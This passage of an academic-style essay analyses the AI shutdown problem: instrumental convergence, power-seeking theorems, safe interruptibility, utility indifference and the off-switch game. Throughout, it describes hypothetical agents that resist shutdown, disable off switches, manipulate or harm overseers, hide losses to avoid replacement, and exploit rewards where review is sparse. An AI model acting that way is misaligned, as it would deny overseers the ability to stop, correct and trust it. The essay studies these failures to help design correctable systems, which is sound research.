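A more general argument also covers systems that nobody scores on presses. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made it in 2008 with the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the example to roboticists who reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug the machine. The reasoning is the same as for Russell's coffee robot, because the chess robot can't win games once it is unplugged. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, but that some people at his lectures stood up and screamed.

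Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is one of Bostrom's examples. Applied to the off switch, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

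1. For most final goals, an agent is more likely to succeed if it stays on.
2. Capable agents recognise what serves their goals and do it.
3. So many capable agents will avoid shutdown.

Bostrom limits the first premise to agents whose goals extend into the future and that can help achieve those goals by staying on. This could include a system built to produce a single translation, since after delivering it the system could keep checking it for errors. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips. It keeps counting them because each count slightly raises the chance that it has succeeded and has no downside for the agent.

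Unlike people, software can be copied. An agent that expects a copy to continue its work may have little reason to protect the original, and Bostrom thinks such agents could have a stronger reason to preserve their goals than any particular copy. Such an agent might accept every shutdown but resist retraining.

The second premise hides a comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that operators will press, and $L$ the utility the agent expects to lose if they do. Preventing the press costs the agent $k$ in time, effort and risk of discovery. Let $m$ be the weight of any other goals that count against interfering, such as honesty. The agent prevents the press only if

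$$pL > k + m.$$

The coffee robot faced a 10% chance of losing coffee worth 10, so $pL$ was 1. Since $k$ was only 0.5, it disabled the switch. If its goals had also given enough weight to its owner's wishes to make $m$ equal to 1, it would have left the switch alone. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect $L$ to be above zero for most goals, but not a reason to expect the whole inequality to hold.

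The inequality also shows why good behaviour may not last. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people for as long as cooperation produces the most digits. If its situation changed so that destroying people would produce more, it would stop cooperating at once. $k$ may fall sharply when an agent gains new abilities or wider access to computers, so years of accepting shutdown while resistance was difficult are weak evidence about what the agent will do once it becomes easy.

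An agent could also avoid shutdown without reasoning about its future. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a case in which the human's final goal is for the agent to shut down. An agent that treats useful steps towards that goal as rewarding in themselves will get some reward for taking them. It may then stay on indefinitely, preparing to shut down, because the preparations bring reward and shutting down would end them.

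The first premise is also open to question. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving its desires. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but none towards self-preservation, and puts the odds of an agent choosing to promote its own survival at no better than even. Clark replies that, whatever the distribution of desires, a goal that takes time to achieve is harder to achieve if the agent is switched off halfway. This is correct and shows the direction of the incentive but, as Clark concedes, not its size.

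### Counting what shutdown closes off

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replace "most goals" with something they can count. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent between them and a reward for each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They then keep the world fixed, vary the rewards, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

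In a simplified version of their example, a robot can settle in any of three rooms or enter a switched-off state that it can never leave. Suppose the four places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot aims to maximize its average reward over a very long time. The rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. In 6 of them, the switched-off state has the reward of 4, so the best plan is to shut down. In the other 18, the best plan is to stay on in one of the rooms. With 99 rooms, shutting down would be best in only 1% of assignments.

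Each of the three rooms is also best in only 6 of the 24 assignments, but shutdown is different because it is irreversible. A robot can pass through a second-best room on its way to the best one and lose almost nothing in the long run, but once it is switched off it can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown entirely, while they tend only to avoid staying forever in any particular place.

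Their larger example is Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of different long-run outcomes. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, including many nothing like the usual score, the best policy does not walk straight into a ghost.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the switched-off state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent that can choose the best of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose from three can expect 3/4. In this sense staying on is a way of seeking power, but the definition also covers ordinary activities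 such as learning to read.

These theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues caution that they do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the results to many other rules for making decisions, so the agent need not act optimally. The more serious limitation is that "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, while developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say only that even a careful designer may find it hard to specify rewards without bad incentives.

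### Trained agents in new situations

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take the effects of training into account. They start from the fact that many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In the game CoinRun, an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and an agent whose goal is to reach the end therefore behave identically in training. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin. Krakovna and Kramar call the goals that fit an agent's training behaviour its training-compatible goals, and assume that training selects one of them at random.

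Suppose the agent is now somewhere new, where it can either shut down or continue into states it never visited in training. Suppose also that it has learned a goal that makes shutdown the better choice. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. For example, shutdown might be worth 5 and a corridor 1 per visit. If the agent's future visits to the corridor count as 3 after discounting, the corridor is worth 3 in total, so the agent shuts down.

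Krakovna and Kramar then swap the two rewards. Shutdown is now worth 1 and the corridor 5 per visit, or 15 in total, so an agent with the swapped goal stays on. It would have behaved the same way during training as an agent with the original goal, because neither state appeared there. The swap turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, provided the discounted visits add up to more than one. Shutdown can only beat repeated visits to the corridor if its single reward is larger, and the swap gives that larger reward to the state the agent can revisit.

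Each revisitable state allows a separate swap. If there are $n$ of them, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour staying on, so at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the goals in such a group lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine revisitable states, that is 90%. The number that qualify increases as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like later work to relax. The agent must learn a goal at all, and all goals compatible with its training must be equally likely. Rewards cannot be negative, which excludes tasks that penalize the agent for every extra step and so might favor stopping. The new situation must also not lead to any state from training. If training had included the switched-off state, the agent could have learned about the reward for being there, and a goal with that reward swapped might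 no longer fit what it had learned. Training a system on requests to stop could therefore undermine the proof, at least in situations similar to those in training.

### Agents that care about more than one thing

Thorstad thinks these arguments need further assumptions, and points out that agents can have several goals. More money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Likewise, even if staying on would serve one of an agent's goals, that does not show that it would serve all of them together, so nobody has shown that $m$ in the inequality is small.

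Respect for human wishes is the goal that matters most here. Thorstad compares an agent to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog wants to eat it but would rather drop it than disobey. An agent could similarly prefer to stay on until somebody asked it to stop.

Clark offers the best reply, which is that a benevolent goal may protect people without protecting their control. An agent that values human welfare has a strong reason not to kill its overseers, but it can make an override less likely without hurting anybody, such as by becoming indispensable or steering what they believe. It might even consider harming the overseers worthwhile. If ten people in a population of a million hold the override, everyone is equally well off, and the agent simply adds up welfare, ruining all ten lives would reduce the total by at most 0.001%. The agent might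 expect a larger loss if the ten were free to change its goal.

Clark states that the calculation assumes the harm is limited to the ten overseers, and that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in having people correct its mistakes. An agent that thought its overseers might catch an error would have a reason to keep them alert and well informed. Clark's reply also works better against a goal of promoting welfare than against the goal Thorstad has in mind, which is respecting operators' decisions. An agent with that goal would count manipulating its operators as a loss in itself, however few of them there were. Thorstad's objection therefore still holds, but only for developers who can give a system that goal and check that it has it.

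### Ordinary avoidance and catastrophe

Thorstad also objects that even if an agent generally avoids shutdown, it would not necessarily do so when the alternative was a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. An existential catastrophe would thwart many goals, including any that involve people, so an agent that avoids shutdown during routine work might accept it to prevent one. Turner and colleagues suggest that their agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they present this as a conjecture.

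Bostrom's pi-calculating agent would lose nothing if humanity disappeared, so the objection does not apply to it. But someone would have to build an agent with only that goal, or train one by accident, and the convergence argument does not show how likely that is. Thorstad is right that the step to catastrophe needs separate evidence.

The objection does much less to support the off-switch assumption. If a model running a shop hid the shop's losses for a month to avoid being replaced, it would not threaten humanity, but the record would be useless as evidence of how the shop was doing.

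### What the counts leave out

Finally, Thorstad objects to counting reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has, however many other ways those values could have been arranged. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and gives these outcomes values of 1 and −100. An agent with the two values swapped would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible outcomes creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

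The counts also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the three-room example, a Dreamland of nine states would contain the highest reward in 9 of every 12 assignments, so the method that predicted that most agents would avoid shutdown now predicts that 75% of agents would choose Dreamland. Either developers can solve the problem of shutdown avoidance by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its choices. Researchers face this modelling choice in practice. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), which studies how fragile an agent's willingness to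 shut down is, represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave.

Thorstad argues, against Krakovna and Kramar, that trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake just because nobody mentioned albino snakes. Language models also learn general concepts, such as theft, and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned to honour requests to stop will probably honour an unfamiliar one, so goals that make an exception for that request are less likely than goals that do not.

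This is a strong objection to the figure of $n/(n+1)$, which should not be read as the chance that a real system will avoid shutdown. The idea behind the figure is harder to dismiss, because CoinRun shows that training can fail to distinguish two goals and leave the agent with the wrong one. Thorstad replies that such examples come from simple systems, and reports that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, gave good moral reasons for refusing a suggestion to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. But a sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had access to a laboratory and a deadline to meet. Thorstad accepts that developers might make systems safer by including many shutdown requests in training.

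Turner's thesis partly addresses the objection that all reward functions are counted equally, because it covers cases where only some are plausible and counts only those. But the theorem cannot establish that enough of the rewards a real training process might produce favour staying on, so someone still has to show this.

### Premises that still lack support

The convergence argument is sound for an agent that pursues a lasting goal, expects to achieve more of it by staying on, can easily prevent operators from pressing the switch, and cares about little else. It is much less certain how many real systems fit that description. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training produces a goal, and Clark regards it as an open question whether the most advanced models represent shutdown as a loss. No theorem here shows how much weight a trained model gives to its operators' wishes, or how much of that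 weight remains in situations unlike its training. Experiments in which some current models have resisted shutdown provide some evidence on these questions, but they cover few kinds of task.

Operators can influence some of these premises more than others. They can raise $k$ by keeping the switch and the logs out of a system's reach, so that it can influence the decision to switch it off only through its work and what it says. They can also weaken their own position by adopting the off-switch assumption. If they score a system on whether the switch goes unpressed, they give it a goal that staying on directly serves, whatever else it was built to do. This scoring does not increase $m$, because a system that successfully misleads its operators incurs no penalty for doing so.

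## Making a system indifferent to the switch

A system that loses something when operators stop it has a reason to prevent them from doing so. Some designs remove that loss, either by ensuring that the system learns nothing from a stop or by making it value stopping and continuing equally. This can make the switch more dependable as a control, but the system can then no longer use a stop as feedback on its work.

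### Learning the wrong lesson from a stop

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person switches it off and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though the person only meant to keep it dry.

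Engineers could delete the interrupted runs from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a forklift robot drives too fast and operators stop every run that is going badly. Deleting those runs leaves only the successful ones, which make speeding look safe.

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An interruption scheme has three parts:

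- a rule, $I$, that gives the chance of an interruption in each situation, such as when the robot nears a cliff or receives an operator's signal;
- a cap, $\theta$, that scales this chance down at first and rises towards 1 over time;
- an interruption policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, that the robot follows during the interruption, such as standing still.

If $\pi$ is the robot's ordinary policy, the chance that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

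$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1-\theta I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The cap exists because the robot has to try every action often enough to learn the task. If operators always stopped it at the door, it would never find out what was outside. But the cap applies even after someone has pressed the button. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow is $\theta = 1 - 1/\ln t$, where $t$ counts steps. After a million steps, the robot would still have about a 7% chance of following its own policy at each step where an operator tried to stop it. That risk may be tolerable while the robot is sorting boxes, but not when a person is in its way.

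A learning system is safely interruptible if, no matter how often operators interrupt it, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best for the original task if there were no further interruptions.

### Why Q-learning ignores a stop and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the value of the action just taken towards a target, which is the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of what comes next. With $g$ as the discount factor and $s'$ as the new situation, the targets are

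$$\text{Q-learning: } r + g\max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + g\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

To estimate an action's value, Q-learning uses the best action available in the situation that follows, while Sarsa uses the action the system actually takes there. Suppose the warehouse robot can sort for 0.6, or go outside for 0 and then carry in a box for 1. On half its trips, an interruption makes it stand still outside, which earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning values going outside at $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, because carrying a box is still the best action there. Sarsa averages over the trips when the robot carried a box and those when it stood still, which gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps fetching boxes and the Sarsa robot stays indoors.

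Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change: when an interruption replaces the robot's next action, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead. Both Q-learning and the modified Sarsa must still record the forced action as the robot's own. If the log instead records an unrewarded attempt to carry a box, the robot will learn that carrying boxes often fails, even with Q-learning.

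The proofs for these two algorithms cover finite worlds in which the robot can get from any situation to any other and never stops trying every action, so they apply to interruptions but not to a shutdown that ends the run. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, which is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently capable learner must resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure about policy search, a family of methods that adjust a whole policy according to the reward it collects. This gap matters because developers generally use these methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

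In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested one such method, an evolution strategy, which tries variations on a policy and favours those that score best. In a small grid, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. The evolution strategy and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left it alone.

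An agent that ignores interruptions can also ignore other losses of control that it should avoid. In another grid, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later actions random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa drank it because they ignored the coming loss of control, just as they ignored the supervisor. The other two algorithms avoided it. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both cases right by recording the whisky's effects as part of the world and the supervisor's stops as changes to the agent's actions, but the designer has to know in advance which events belong in each category.

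### A red button in a grid world

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) changed what the agent perceives during an interruption and kept the learning algorithm the same. Their agent earned 10 points for each step in a blue cell and lost 1 for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes touched a red button, after which remote control moved the agent away from the blue cell. The agent could prevent this by going to the button and disabling it. It trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

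| Set-up | Score per trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions send the agent into a simulation | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but with an immediate return to reality | 9,758 | No |

The agent lost only 22 points by disabling the button, equivalent to two steps spent away from the blue cell, while the agent in the second row lost more than 4,300 by accepting interruptions. It accepted them because it had finished learning before they began. The agent in the third row used Q-learning and still learned to disable the button, probably because the algorithm did not record the remote-controlled moves as the agent's own and so treated the interruptions as part of the world.

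In the fourth set-up, pressing the button replaces the agent's sensor data with data from a simulated copy of the grid and sends its commands to a simulated body. The agent keeps collecting simulated reward while a person moves the real robot, so it loses no reward from the interruption. When the interruption ends, a frozen copy of the agent walks the real robot back to the blue cell, and the learning copy stays in the simulation until the robot arrives. Without this gradual return, the agent loses reward on the walk back. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the 1-point penalty, an agent without the gradual return disabled the button every time, but the full version still did not disable it.

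The perfect score in the fourth row overstates how much work the robot did. The real robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps, about a quarter of the trial, under remote control or walking back, and it did no useful work during that time. The recorded reward does not show this loss.

Riedl and Harrison offer no proof that the method always works, and it fails if the agent can inspect or change the software that switches its inputs. The simulation must also be no easier or harder than reality, or the agent will learn to seek or avoid the button. Matching the difficulty is simple in a grid. For a model running an office shop, the simulation would need believable customers, and a model that can recognise tests might recognise the simulation too.

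### Equalising the value of stopping and carrying on

A system that plans ahead may know it could be stopped even if it has never been interrupted. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. Normally, the AI would take control of the detonator before turning against them. If it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do so. Armstrong's method creates this indifference by changing the AI's utility function, which requires access to the function but works even if nobody understands the AI's goals.

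*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to a shutdown button. The system has one utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, and another that rewards shutting down, $U_S$. It uses $U_N$ unless somebody presses the button, in which case it uses $U_S$. The paper rejects the more obvious remedy of penalising the system for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the system would still have an incentive to avoid correction and would search for ways to do so that the penalties did not cover.

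Simply combining a utility function for normal operation with one for shutdown can give a system a reason to prevent a press of the off switch or to cause one. Suppose a delivery robot expects a utility of 10 from normal operation and 2 from shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the switch. Its expected utility is 6, so it would give up as much as 4 to make sure that nobody does. If shutting down were worth 15, it would try to get somebody to press the switch, perhaps by doing damage.

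Soares and colleagues add a correction, $f$, to the shutdown utility. For each action $a$ that the robot might take before the press, it is

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

In the example, $f = 10 - 2 = 8$. The robot's expected utility is now 10 whether or not anyone presses the switch, so it would lose by giving up any utility to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down after a press. If carrying on after the press is worth 0 under $U_S$, the corrected values are 10 for shutting down and 8 for carrying on.

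The correction has to change whenever the value of normal operation changes. If the robot wins a contract that raises that value to 15, a correction fixed at 8 would again leave it with a reason to protect itself, so $f$ has to rise to 13.

### What an indifferent system neglects

Nalisnick explains in *The Off-Switch Problem* that a system with this correction chooses its first action as if shutdown were impossible, so it assigns no value to preparing for shutdown. Suppose the delivery robot starts a fleet of automated carts. Giving them a stop function lowers utility in normal operation by 0.01. Without that function, the carts will keep driving after the robot shuts down, which lowers the shutdown utility to −100.

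| Carts | Normal operation | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Value with or without a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop function | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Without one | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The robot leaves out the stop function because the correction compensates it for the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that such a system will not give up any utility, however little, to make its shutdown go better. For the same reason, the robot will not give up 0.01 units of utility to repair its broken button, and it will not build stoppable successors if building unstoppable ones yields slightly more utility.

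The correction also distorts choices about events linked to the press. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of normal operation, given no press, is 10. This calculation repeats the mistake of the engineers who deleted every run that operators had stopped, because it counts only the tosses without a press. The correction then raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the agent prefers to build the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

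An agent that could not reach the button might instead do something destructive whenever it had an unlucky outcome, so that people would press the button. A log of presses would then partly reflect the agent's bad luck. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve this problem. They think the neglect of stop functions is harder to fix because the compensation itself causes it.

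The post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a more general reason for the difficulty. Suppose a robot prefers a large delivery to a small one, but would give up nothing to exchange either for shutdown, or shutdown for either. If shutdown has a single value for the robot, it must equal the value of each delivery, which is impossible because the robot values them differently. Utility indifference avoids this problem by letting the value of shutdown change with the robot's other prospects. Both failures arise because the robot can raise that value, by saving money on the carts or by arranging for the switch to be pressed after bad news.

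### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, repairs some of these failures for an agent that runs a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. It can also give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay. When each round of lobbying postponed the press by 1.5 steps or more, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life. With a correction that it calculated at the moment of the press, the agent did not lobby, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

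Holtman attributes part of the earlier failure to a modelling choice. Soares and colleagues had assumed that nothing in the world could alter the agent's utility function, so the agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where events can corrupt it. By protecting its reward function, the agent then also protects its shutdown instructions. Holtman also penalises the agent heavily in any situation where it could not carry out those instructions to a minimum standard. With this penalty, the agent gave up a car to protect equipment it would need only after the switch was pressed. When it built a second petrol line, it chose one that would obey a stop signal.

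Holtman proves that the agent behaves as intended in a large class of worlds, but the design still relies on several assumptions:

- **Other systems.** A line that made only petrol engines would escape the penalty, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. Holtman assumes that capable agents will usually want to keep control of the systems they build.
- **The cost of tampering.** The agent left the button alone when interfering with it cut that step's production by 1%. When interfering raised production by 1%, it either pressed the button or disabled it.
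- **A world without strong attackers.** An offer of six extra petrol cars was enough to make the agent delete its own correction. An added penalty raised the price above 5,000 cars, but a large penalty can also make an agent overspend on protection or give in to blackmail.

The agent also makes odd investments. In one run, it spent the last step before the press improving a petrol line it would never use. Holtman reports that later work found a case in which an agent meets all the formal conditions but is still less corrigible than people would like.

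Another obstacle is that Holtman's agent plans with an explicit reward function. Training a language model does not produce a separate utility function to which developers could add a correction. For such models, Holtman's proof describes a goal for designers more than a method they can apply now.

### Stops as feedback and stops as control

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) roughly summarises Orseau and Armstrong's approach as updating the system after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. The system therefore learns nothing from the update about whether it deserved to be stopped. RLIF instead penalised the step before each intervention, which let the robot learn from interventions but also gave it a reason to avoid them by any means available.

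Anyone who relies on the off-switch assumption faces a dilemma. When shutdowns are the only feedback, a system that learns from them may learn to avoid them without doing better work, while a system that is indifferent to them gets no feedback.

The dilemma concerns what the system learns. Operators can still learn from its stops, and they may learn more from an indifferent system because it does not try to avoid being stopped. Langlois and Everitt tested this with a task that an agent could do in simulation or in reality. Either way, it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Whenever the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw there.

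Q-learning exploited the flaw in both the simulated and the real task, and the supervisor kept catching it. Ordinary Sarsa moved to the simulated task, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy exploited the flaw only in reality and earned the most reward. Ranking the agents by how rarely the supervisor stopped them would put Q-learning last. Langlois and Everitt say it is arguably among the best, because its repeated failures make the faulty reward obvious. But Q-learning will keep failing until somebody corrects the reward, so relying on it is a poor way to find faults that do serious damage each time.

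### Reviewing the stopped run

Operators could try to avoid the dilemma by separating stopping the system from correcting it. They would stop the system without penalising it, study a recording of the run, and then correct it in another way, such as by changing its reward. If a robot nearly drove off a loading dock, for example, they could add a penalty for approaching the edge. The robot would learn to avoid the edge without having a direct reason to avoid the switch.

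Whether this works depends on which runs people review. Suppose a dangerous shortcut earns a robot 1 extra point, and reviewers deduct 5 whenever they find it. If they review only stopped runs, and operators stop 40% of the runs with a shortcut, the shortcut changes the robot's expected score by $1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1$. Where operators have a poor view, they might stop only 10% of such runs, and the change is then $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = +0.5$. The robot therefore learns to take the shortcut where operators are less likely to stop it, because a stop leads to a review that can lower its score, even though the stop itself carries no penalty.

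Reviewing a random 40% of all runs removes this incentive. The robot then loses 1 point on average by taking the shortcut, wherever the operators are looking, unless it can also hide the shortcut from the recording. Reviewers can still use stopped runs to find new faults, as long as they then check other runs for those faults too.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use random checks in a similar way. In their example, a robot gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. If it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, it gives wristbands to everybody. In the corrected version, a person checks the identification of a random 1% of customers, and only drinks served to those customers affect the robot's reward. The robot gains a point if the customer was old enough and loses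 one if not. It cannot influence who is checked, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The drawback is that the robot gets feedback on only about 100 of every 10,000 customers.

The second channel resolves the dilemma only by giving up the premise "enough". The reviews supply the feedback and can find faults in runs that nobody stopped. They also bring back the problem of "independence" in another form, because a system that learns from corrections may try to influence the people who correct it. Holtman warns that it could manipulate people into removing rules that limit its score, or into making it less willing to accept later corrections. Holtman therefore suggests giving such systems a stop that they are indifferent to, so that operators can still halt one whose corrections have led it badly astray.

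## The off-switch game: treating shutdown as information

An indifferent system accepts a stop because it loses nothing by stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a small model, the off-switch game, to argue that a system can have a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The robot in the game tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is, so the person's decision whether to press the switch gives it useful evidence.

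### How the game works

A robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The action has some value $U$ for her, positive if it would do her good and negative if it would do her harm. The robot tries to make this value as high as possible but doesn't know what $U$ is. The owner knows $U$, but she could not have written all her preferences down for the robot in advance. The robot has three options:

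- act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling the switch, which yields $U$;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that she either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or presses the switch, which yields 0.

A rational owner presses the switch only if $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is $\max(U,0)$. The robot has to average over the values it considers possible, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$, while acting is worth $E[U]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

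$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Suppose the robot thinks that $U$ is +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 6 = 1.0$, while waiting is worth $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 0 = 2.8$. The gain of 1.8 is the expected harm that the owner would prevent.

If the action had an even chance of being good, acting would be worth −1, and a robot that could not ask its owner would switch itself off. Waiting would be worth 2, because the owner could allow a good action that the robot would otherwise have abandoned. In general, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that can wait also has no reason to press its own switch, unlike the agent with a utility correction that built an arm to press the button after bad news.

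All this depends on the owner's decision following $U$. If the switch were instead pressed at random half the time, waiting in the first example would be worth half of 1.0, and the robot would do better to act at once. The model therefore assumes the premises "notice", "press" and "reach" and derives part of "independence" from them, namely that the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

### When the human gets it wrong

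Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

$$0.7(1-e)\times 4 - 0.3e \times 6 = 2.8 - 4.6e.$$

Acting is still worth 1.0, so waiting is worth less than acting once $e$ rises above about 0.39. A robot with these beliefs would let its owner decide even if she got slightly more than a third of her decisions wrong.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let the robot have any beliefs about $U$ and let the human's two kinds of mistake have different rates. They show that the robot's choice then depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. If the owner stops good actions at a rate $e_{\text{stop}}$ and lets bad ones through at a rate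 $e_{\text{miss}}$, waiting in the example is worth

$$2.8(1-e_{\text{stop}}) - 1.8\,e_{\text{miss}}.$$

If the owner approves everything, waiting is worth exactly 1.0, the same as acting. The robot therefore has no reason to bypass her as long as she never stops a good action, however many bad ones she misses. But if she catches every bad action and also stops more than about 64% of the good ones, the robot does better without her. False alarms give this robot its reason to disable the switch, which is a problem because operators who face a possible disaster ought to stop systems on suspicion. By contrast, a robot that would otherwise switch itself off has no reason to wait for a human who lets too many bad actions through.

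Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more erratic choices. With $\beta = 2$, she would stop the action worth +4 about 12% of the time and let the one worth −6 through about 5% of the time, and waiting would still be worth about 2.4. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting is

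$$\sigma^2 S - |\mu|\,C.$$

$S$ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with $U$, and $C$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if her presses were random. The paper's example of a negative total is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly sure of what it should do, and the toddler's presses would give it little information about how to drive, so putting an off switch within the toddler's reach would be irresponsible.

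### A robot that is nearly sure

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The next table keeps the values of +4 and −6 and changes only the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
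| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 3.990 | 3.996 | 0.15% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

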